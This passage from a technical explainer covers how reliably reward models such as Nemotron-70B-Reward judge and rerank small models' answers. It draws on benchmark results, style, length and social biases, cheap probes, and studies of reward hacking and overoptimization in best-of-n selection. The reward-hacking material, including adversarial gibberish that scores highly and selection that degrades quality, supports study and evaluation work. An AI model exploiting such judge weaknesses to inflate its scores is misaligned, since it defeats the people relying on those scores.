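| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 63% | 53% | 59% | 54% | 56% |

Each pair has a right answer, so disagreement among people can't explain these errors. On graduate-level science no judge scored above 63%, and on code NVIDIA's older judge did no better than guessing. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on how convincing each solution looks, and two solutions by the same model often look alike.

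JudgeBench works similarly, with pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a score of 73.7% for the 2025 successor to Nemotron-70B-Reward. The best model in NVIDIA's later paper, *RLBFF*, reached 81.4% in September 2025.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original RewardBench. Each of its 1,865 prompts has four answers and, except in one category, only one is right, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in a judge's training data. New categories test whether judges can detect factual errors and whether they can tell if an answer follows precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Another new category, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".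 A judge does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another, such as red over green.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires the judge to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right on 94% of pairs would do this 0.94³ = 83% of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the three comparisons share the same right answer and so are not independent. The format therefore explains at most about 11 of the 20 points, and the rest must come from the harder questions and answers.

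| Judge | Staying on topic | Safety | Ties | Facts | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 70B | 86.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.2 | 94.2 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 75.8 |
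| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B (Llama) | 96.0 | 93.1 | 67.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 74.7 |

The paper's list of 21 top judges, where the lowest score is 72.5, includes no Nemotron model. The most similar model is the Allen Institute's 70B judge, which started from the same Llama chat model as Nemotron-70B-Reward but was trained on different data. It picked the answer that followed a precise instruction only 41.9% of the time. Researchers whose prompts contain such instructions should, where possible, use a program to check whether the answers follow them.

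An 8B judge scored highest, and a 3B judge scored within two points of the 70B one. Malik and colleagues found that larger judges scored higher when trained on the same data. But a newer small judge can match an older large one with much less compute, which weakens the case for using a 70B judge by default.

Language models still helped set some of the labels. For factual questions, the researchers kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed about 30% of the items. This makes the labels more reliable, but a judge that makes the same mistake as both models would still be marked correct. *RMB*, a 2024 benchmark that also includes items with more than two answers, depends more heavily on machine labels because a language model judged which of its answers were better.

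### Does accuracy predict good selection?

In theory, pairwise accuracy should determine how much a judge improves best-of-n. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Turning the earlier formula around gives the within-prompt correlation for an accuracy a:

ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2))

Multiplying by 1.03 then gives the expected gain in true quality from choosing among four candidates.

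| Pairwise accuracy | Within-prompt correlation | Best-of-4 gain, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 67% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 94% | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The formula is useful only if the judge's accuracy was measured on pairs like the ones it will rank. For a judge with 94% accuracy, the formula predicts almost perfect selection. Real rerankers select less accurately because their candidates are harder to tell apart than RewardBench's answers.

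In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the link between a reward model's accuracy and how well it selects answers. They trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy ranked RewardBench's answers in the same order as the gold reward, and how much of the gain from selecting with the gold reward remained when the proxy selected instead.

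The proxies' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they selected outputs, but proxies with similar accuracy could still differ considerably in selection. Selection on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in the other categories.

In one of their experiments, the correlation was lower when the test answers came only from the model that wrote the candidates (0.64) than when they were RewardBench's original mix. This seems to conflict with the advice to test a judge on the small model's own answers. But these ten judges differed mainly in how many random label errors they had been trained on, which almost any test would show. Judges from different companies miss different kinds of mistakes, and a test reveals this only if its answers contain those mistakes.

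Wen and colleagues also tested five answers per prompt instead of two. This raised the correlation for best-of-n from 0.64 to 0.65–0.68 with most ways of scoring the ranking. Even with the total number of answers fixed, using more answers per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found a much weaker link for RewardBench. They had 14 existing judges each choose among up to 1,024 solutions to mathematics problems, and measured how far the results fell short of an ideal judge's. This shortfall correlated closely with the judges' performance in ordinary best-of-64 selection, but scores on RewardBench's mathematics items explained at most 3% of its variation.

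The items were the problem because people wrote the correct solutions and an early version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so a judge could often tell them apart by style alone. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions and took the wrong ones from randomly chosen models, the items explained 60% to 82% of the variation. With nine wrong solutions for each correct one, they explained 80% to 94%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones is a more reliable test.

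The most favorable result comes from *RewardBench 2*. An 8B model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and 113 reward models each selected one answer per prompt. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Malik and colleagues used a weak generator because a stronger one gave so many correct answers that the choice of judge mattered less. The weak generator also makes the result more relevant to small models.

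However, the correlation of 0.87 depends partly on including some very bad judges. The paper gives detailed scores for 17 of its own reward models, including some trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is 0.91. Without the three weakest it falls to 0.65. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results, 14 stronger judges |
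|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench, a test of resistance to style | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 0.85 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.88 |

These figures are imprecise because they cover only 14 judges. The 95% interval for RewardBench 2, for example, runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The checkable-answer test also has an advantage, because two of its five sources, MATH and IFEval, were among the seven tests used for selection. Still, the table helps explain why the studies disagree. Almost any benchmark can separate a broken judge from a working one, but choosing between two good judges is harder, and the original RewardBench is a poor guide to that. One judge in this group scored 7 points higher than another on RewardBench 2, yet its selected answers averaged 3.6 points worse.

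### The best selector may not be the best trainer

The best judge for selecting answers may not produce the best training data, so a researcher who uses the judge to label training data needs a different test. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label the same sets of 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each judge's labels, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Training on Athene-RM-70B's labels raised the Chatbot Arena score from 1178 to 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original model. Training on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's labels did not clearly change the score, which was 1172.

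Among these nine judges, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models when used for training. Accuracy on human votes was the best single kind of measure for predicting the trained model's quality. The benchmark's strongest predictor had a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine judges, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. A judge's results on its weakest types of prompt predicted the trained model's quality better than its average result did, perhaps because training can exploit any weakness.

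Malik and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between a judge's test scores and its usefulness in training when they used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the model towards higher scores. Their starting model, Tulu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A judge built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best of the 17 judges at selecting answers, but training with it raised the average only to 54.5. A judge built from the Tulu model scored 17 points lower on RewardBench 2, but training with it raised the average to 60.7.

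They conclude that a judge used for PPO should come from the same family as the model it trains. Nemotron-70B-Reward comes from Llama, so using it to train a Qwen model with PPO could cause problems. A shared family may matter less for DPO. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a 7B judge from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised Llama's score by 26 points, more than some judges built from Llama did.

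## Errors from style, length and unfamiliar answers

The formula linking accuracy to selection treated a judge's mistakes as random noise. Judges also make errors that consistently shift scores in one direction, such as giving extra points to any answer with a bulleted list, and a reranker trained on the judge's scores can learn these errors. Suppose every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a list adds 2 points. In a single pair, the random errors can hide the bonus. Over 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, the random error in the average score difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points (4 × √2 / √1,000), while the bonus is still 2, so the reranker will learn to add points for lists.

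### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how easily style overrides correctness. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a judge can't do well by recognizing the stronger model. For chat questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o several times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution.

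By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a second version, then summarize that version to make a short third one. Each prompt has three versions of a correct answer and three of a wrong one, which makes nine comparisons. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the three "hard" ones, the reverse is true. On chat questions, a short correct answer averages 40 tokens and a formatted wrong one averages 489.

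In one example, an 8B reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct answer describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that Nemotron-70B-Reward was right on 92.2% of easy comparisons and 48.0% of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. A simple model can separate the two influences. Suppose the score gap between the correct and the wrong answer varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 1. Correctness adds d to the gap on average, and a more polished style adds s. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

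easy accuracy = Φ(d + s)

normal accuracy = Φ(d)

hard accuracy = Φ(d − s)

The last two columns of this table come from solving the first and third equations.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, d | Style, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2 | 76.8 | 48.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on the 2024 preferences | 91.0 | 82.1 | 64.5 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 2025 English successor | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
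| 2025 multilingual judge | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

Style affected Nemotron-70B-Reward's score slightly more than correctness did. The model predicts 75% accuracy on the normal comparisons, close to the actual 76.8%.

New preference data explains only part of the successor's improvement. NVIDIA trained the judge in the second row on the 2024 preferences, but started from a newer Llama model and trained it directly with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. These two changes accounted for 16.5 of the 23.1 points by which the successor beat Nemotron-70B-Reward on hard comparisons. Either the newer Llama model is harder to mislead with style, or the regression stage and extrapolation in the 2024 recipe made Nemotron-70B-Reward easier to mislead.

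Training data also affects these errors. For the code part of the newer dataset, NVIDIA told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A judge trained only on that part had the highest score on easy comparisons, 94.0%, but scored only 52.2% on hard ones.

Length affected the English successor much more than formatting did. When both answers were short, it chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, it chose the same short correct answer only 59.8% of the time, and adding formatting to the long answer lowered this to 54.9%. For the multilingual judge, the corresponding figures were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%.

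The multilingual judge's scores were less affected by style than the other judges' scores, but chat models trained with it gained the least on Arena Hard. It may not have been worse for training, because GPT-4 graded that test, and style strongly affects GPT-4's grades too.

RM-Bench counts a judge as wrong whenever it favors the incorrect answer, even if that answer contains much more useful information. On chat questions, some people might prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct 40-token summary. That preference is harder to justify in mathematics and code, where the wrong solution fails. The judge that scored highest on RM-Bench in 2024, an 8B Skywork model, was right on only 28.4% of hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

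The hard comparisons are still useful for choosing a judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, compares three prompted Qwen models as possible judges for training. The chosen 27-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 235-billion-parameter one on three benchmarks, and its largest lead was on the hard comparisons.

### Lists, bold text and links

RM-Bench changes length and formatting together in many of its pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested features one at a time instead. The study collected answers from seven chat models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, chose answers that contained a feature such as bold text, and removed only that feature to make 200 pairs per feature. A judge that ignores the feature should favor each version about half the time.

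| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

The figures show how often the version with the feature won. All four judges favored bold text, but they disagreed about emojis and links, so a researcher can't assume that one judge's biases carry over to another. The test did not include Nemotron-70B-Reward.

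OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%. Correcting some biases can evidently leave others in place or strengthen them.

People also like some of these features. In Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of winning answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. These gaps may partly arise because better models format more, or because lists make answers easier to read. A judge trained to predict human choices should therefore give formatting some weight. The judge makes an error when it gives formatting more weight than people do, or rewards it where it doesn't help.

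Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the feature under study from a public preference dataset and trained an 8B reward model on the rest. They then added pairs that differed only in that feature, always labelling the version with the feature as better.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
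| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. These pairs were unusually effective because the two answers differed in no other way. In ordinary data, other differences would weaken the effect. But a researcher who trains a small reranker on tens of thousands of scores from a judge is likely to include many near-identical answers that differ mainly in format, and the judge will consistently score the same format higher.

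Deleting all formatted answers removed 57% of the training pairs in a later experiment and made the reward model less accurate on RewardBench. A better method gives the model two outputs during training, one for quality, r_Q, and one for format, r_F. The Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, r_Q + r_F. A second term penalizes correlation between r_Q and a count of a format feature, such as bold words, and rewards correlation between r_F and that count. The format output then captures the preference for bold text, so the judge can rank answers by r_Q alone. In the best version for bold text, the win rate of bold answers fell from 89.0% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

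### Whether longer answers are better

NVIDIA used Nemotron-70B-Reward to train Llama 3.1 70B with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Wang and colleagues report that the average length of Llama's answers on one benchmark grew 27%, from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The answers grew longer even though NVIDIA had instructed its annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

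They reply that the extra text was useful. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled score, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, rose from 38.1 to 57.6. If the model had only learned to write more, this score should not have risen so much.

The reply is reasonable but does not rule out a smaller style effect, because GPT-4 Turbo was the grader and controlling for length does not remove its preference for bold text, lists or links. Wang and colleagues caution that GPT-4 Turbo may not be able to judge answers from models stronger than itself.

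They also used DPO to train the same Llama model on the human preferences without the reward model. Its answers became shorter, averaging about 1,500 characters, so the preference data doesn't always push a model towards longer answers. The reward model may have added the preference for length, but REINFORCE also changed the chat model much more than DPO did, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

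A researcher can measure the effect with human ratings of a few hundred pairs of answers from the small model. For each pair, let Δ be the judge's score gap, ΔQ the difference in human ratings, and ΔL the difference in length, in hundreds of words. A linear regression then fits

Δ = a ΔQ + b ΔL

Here b is the number of points the judge adds for 100 extra words when people rate two answers equally. If the fit gives a = 2 and b = 1, 100 extra words raise the score as much as half a rating point. Noise in the ratings can make b too large when people also prefer longer answers, so averaging ratings from several people helps.

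### Social bias

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on pairs built from existing datasets about safety, ethics and stereotypes. One dataset, StereoSet, gives a short context with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Its 2,123 pairs cover race, profession, gender and religion. Another, WinoGender, has sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the pronoun.

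The researchers studied five leading reward models in detail, none of them from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. One of the five, Skywork's 8B model, had opposite biases on StereoSet that nearly canceled out. It scored the stereotype higher in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but in 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion, which left an overall rate of 51%. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none significantly favored the opposite.

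Models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to be more accurate on the safety and ethics questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 24 models. RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09). For race and religion, higher-scoring models avoided stereotypes more often (0.56 and 0.52), but this was mostly a difference between families of base models, such as Llama and Mistral. The correlation disappeared among models within the same family.

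A judge can also show little gender bias on one test and more on another. ArmoRM 8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five judges on StereoSet, choosing them in 67% of pairs. Results depended on the prompt as well. Skywork's judge favored the male version of a WinoGender sentence 73% of the time, but only 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion.

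The judges sometimes avoided a stereotype by choosing an irrelevant sentence. When the choice was between a stereotypical continuation and an unrelated sentence, four of the five judges chose the continuation in 87% to 95% of pairs, but InternLM2 7B chose the unrelated sentence in 56%. If that carried over to reranking, InternLM2 7B could select an answer that did not address the question. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it favored the relevant sentence, as the other judges did.

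These tests use single sentences, and the researchers did not check how the biases affect reranking. The risk is greatest when a small model's candidate outputs differ in how they describe people, for example in stories, reference letters or career advice.

### Answers unlike those in the training data

Small models, especially ones with little instruction training, fail in ways that large chat models rarely do. They repeat a sentence until they reach the output limit, stop halfway through a sentence, or write fluently about something the user did not ask about. A base model may finish its answer, then invent the user's next question and answer that too.

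Nemotron-70B-Reward was trained on few examples of how to rank two very bad answers. Its training pairs came from models much more capable than one with half a billion parameters. When both answers were so bad that choosing was pointless, annotators could mark neither as valid, and NVIDIA excluded those judgments. For the 2025 dataset, it went further and removed a pair if even one annotator had chosen this option. The exclusion makes sense for cleaning data, but it removes examples of a choice that a reranker sometimes has to make.

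The loss function shows why missing examples matter. For a preferred answer with vector h₁ and a rejected one with h₂, each training step changes the last layer's weights, w, in proportion to

(1 − σ(Δ)) (h₁ − h₂)

Training on pairs of answers changes the final layer's weights only where the two answers' vectors h differ. If an entry of h encodes repetition but has the same value for both answers in every training pair, its weight never changes. The score for a repetitive answer then depends partly on that weight's initial value. This explanation is simplified, because training also changes the earlier layers, and the regression stage may have taught the model something about very bad answers.

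Different failures could raise or lower the score. A repetitive answer is long, so a preference for length could offset the penalty for repetition. The scoring program usually adds the end-of-answer marker even to a truncated answer, so the reward model receives text that stops mid-sentence but is marked as finished, which few training examples would contain. An answer that exceeds the 4,096-token limit may lose its ending or cause an error, depending on the software.

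Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that Nemotron-70B-Reward can give a high score to a long answer with gibberish in the middle. They searched deliberately for such failures, so the result does not show how often a small model's ordinary mistakes would mislead the reward model.

### Judges trained on stronger models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of how well judges transfer between strong and weak models. Nine chat models were divided into two groups by how often they solved difficult mathematics problems. The weak group, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, solved 17% to 26% on a single try, and the strong group solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of answers came from the same model and contained one correct and one incorrect answer.

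They trained three judges on each group's answers, using three training methods, which gave nine comparisons. Each judge was a generative model that compared two answers in writing. A verdict counted only if it was right in both orders of the answers.

| Comparison | Range across nine tests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on strong answers: accuracy on weak answers minus accuracy on strong ones | −3.4 to +1.9 points | −1.6 |
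| Tested on weak answers: trained on strong minus trained on weak | −3.3 to +2.1 points | −1.1 |
| Trained on weak answers: accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 points | −3.6 |

The second row is the most relevant to a researcher with a small model, because it compares two judges on the same weak answers. Training the judge on weak answers instead of strong ones would have gained only about a point on average. Judges trained on weak answers had more trouble with strong ones, so a judge is more likely to need retraining when the models it evaluates improve.

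Questions absent from training lowered accuracy more than new answers to familiar questions did, with a gap of up to 10.2 points. A researcher working on an unusual subject therefore has reason to worry about the prompts as well as the model that answers them.

These results are reassuring only for answers that are wrong in ordinary ways, such as the complete but incorrect solutions that a 7B chat model usually writes when it fails. No published test seems to measure how accurately a large reward model ranks answers from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The closest evidence is the reranking experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, in which an 8B reward model greatly improved accuracy on school mathematics. The Stanford projects used a much smaller model but had no human ratings of the candidates, so they could not measure the judge's accuracy.

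The 2025 successor may handle small models' answers better, because *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes answers from 17 models, two of which are Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. But the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for those two models' answers, and the dataset still leaves out pairs that annotators marked invalid.

### Cheap probes

To look for these errors without collecting many human ratings, a researcher can alter an answer in a way that has a known effect on its quality, then check whether the score changes as it should.

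*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's prompts and answers, such as adding typos, deleting words, putting quotation marks around the text, or appending empty phrases like "and true is true". Most changes applied equally to the better and the worse answer, so their ranking should have stayed the same even if both became less readable. Leading reward models often reversed the ranking, and under some changes their accuracy fell below chance.

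In RewardBench's mathematics questions, a judge can pick out the correct solution by its format, because correct solutions put the final answer in a box and wrong ones put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a judge's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

They also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, which made it more robust to other changes too. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, these changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 before the training. However, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. A researcher training a small reranker could use the same method.

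A useful set of probes for a small model starts with 100 prompts and one complete, correct answer to each, preferably written by the small model. A short program can make most of the altered versions of these answers.

| Probe | How to make it | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | Add three sentences that repeat the answer in other words | Original higher, or nearly equal |
| Truncated | Cut the answer in the middle of a sentence, about halfway through | Original higher |
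| Shuffled | Put the sentences in random order | Original higher |
| Looped | Repeat the last sentence 20 times | Original much higher |
| Off-topic | Use a good answer to a different prompt | Original much higher |
| Formatted | Add bold text and bullets without changing the words | Nearly equal |
| Pronoun swap | Change "he" to "she" where gender is irrelevant | Nearly equal |
| Polished error | Insert one factual error, then add detail and formatting | Original higher |

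Some altered answers need a quick check by hand, because shuffling a list of unrelated tips does no harm and cutting a long answer may remove only padding. For the off-topic probe, an answer about a neighboring subject is a better test than a random one. If the question is about boiling eggs, an answer about frying them shows whether the judge's score depends on how well the answer fits the question, while an answer about the French Revolution is too easy a test.

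The judge should also compare altered answers with each other. A truncated answer to the right question should usually beat a complete answer to the wrong one, and a padded answer should beat a looped one. These pairs test how well the judge chooses between two flawed answers, the kind of comparison its training data covers least well.

Scoring the originals and all eight altered versions takes 900 calls to the judge. When the original should win and does so in 95 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 89% to 98%. When the two versions should score nearly the same, each should win about half the time, and fewer than 40 or more than 60 wins out of 100 suggests a bias.

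The size of a bias matters as well as its direction. Suppose adding bullets raises an answer's score by 1.5 points. In one of the Stanford projects, a trained model's scores had a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so the gap between the scores of two of its answers would have a standard deviation of 3.7 × √2 = 5.2. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 23% of them are smaller than 1.5 points. In those pairs, adding bullets to the lower-scoring answer would make it win.

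A judge that passes the probes may still choose badly among ordinary candidates, whose differences are usually subtler than a missing half or a repeated sentence. A failed probe is more informative because it identifies a specific fault in the judge before the researcher spends money on labels. Some faults in the answers are also easy to detect without the judge. The program that runs the small model can record whether an answer ended naturally or reached the output limit, and a few lines of code can count repeated phrases.

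## Why selecting harder can make answers worse

Sampling more candidates raises the top score, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the blue-sky example, the judge scored four answers and people rated them. Those scores and ratings are enough to calculate how best-of-n would have done with two or three candidates, by averaging over every possible pair or trio.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average human rating of the pick |
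|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.5 | 6.00 |
| 2 | −18.6 | 7.17 |
| 3 | −17.9 | 7.25 |
| 4 | −17.5 | 7.00 |

The score rises with each increase in the number of candidates, but the rating peaks at three. With three candidates, answer B is sometimes missing, and the judge then picks D, which people preferred to B. This prompt is invented, so it can't show that the effect is real, but the same pattern appears in experiments with thousands of candidates.

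### The winner's curse

In best-of-n, the candidate with the top score is often one that the judge overrates, and more so as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth and so pays too much.

Suppose the quality of a small model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winner's lead in score then comes from higher quality and the rest from error.

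| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Lead in true quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

The overrating more than doubles between 4 and 64 candidates, but so does the gain in quality. The overrating therefore makes the score misleading without making the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that with this kind of error, a higher score always means higher quality on average. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

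### How quality can fall

Among ordinary answers, longer ones may usually be better, so a reward model learns to add points for length. It still adds them when the extra text no longer helps, so selecting hard enough on its scores favors answers that are too long. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem: a reward model can be accurate on the answers a language model typically writes but inaccurate on the ones that best-of-n selects.

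To see how this plays out, let u be an answer's percentile on the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and suppose its true quality is

q(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰

The second term is tiny for most answers (0.0005 at the median) and large only near the top. Quality rises to 0.75 at the 84th percentile, then falls to 0.5 for the highest-scoring answer, which is no better than the median one.

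The best of n answers has density n uⁿ⁻¹, as in the KL calculation for reranking, so the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k). The average quality of the selected answer is therefore

n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 10)

| Candidates | Average percentile on the judge's score | Average true quality | Picks above the 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 51% |
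| 6 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 94% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.55 | over 99% |

Quality peaks at six candidates, and by 64 more than half of the gain over a single answer is lost. Quality approaches 0.5 as the number of candidates grows, so it never falls below the 0.45 of a single answer. Overoptimization can therefore make choosing from many candidates worse than choosing from a few, even when it is still better than not selecting at all.

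This judge would score very well on a benchmark. It orders about 93% of random pairs correctly, because most pairs include no answer from the top of the range, where the judge goes wrong. At this accuracy, the earlier formula for converting accuracy into selection gains would predict nearly perfect results, but it assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed.

### The first measured curves

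Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the fall in a controlled experiment. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. It scored pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then selected answers, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

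The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, one formula fitted all the gold curves:

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the best-of-n divergence calculated earlier. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

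Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score of their picks fell less. More training data also raised the gold score and made it fall less, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

Generator size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one because its answers started out better, but answer quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. If the result holds more widely, a small generator doesn't need a different n to avoid overoptimization.

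"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also trained the generator with reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimize. The two methods' gold-score curves looked similar when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

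### The same experiment with a Nemotron judge

Someone who trains a small reranker on Nemotron-70B-Reward's scores is repeating this experiment, with the 70B judge as the gold reward and the reranker as the proxy. The curve is easy to measure because it needs no human labels. The reranker chooses from larger and larger sets of candidates, and the 70B judge scores each choice. If those scores start to fall, the reranker is choosing from too many candidates. Human ratings may be falling even while the judge's scores rise, because the curve doesn't capture the judge's own errors.

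*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports almost exactly this experiment, with the 2025 successor, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Qwen rerankers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

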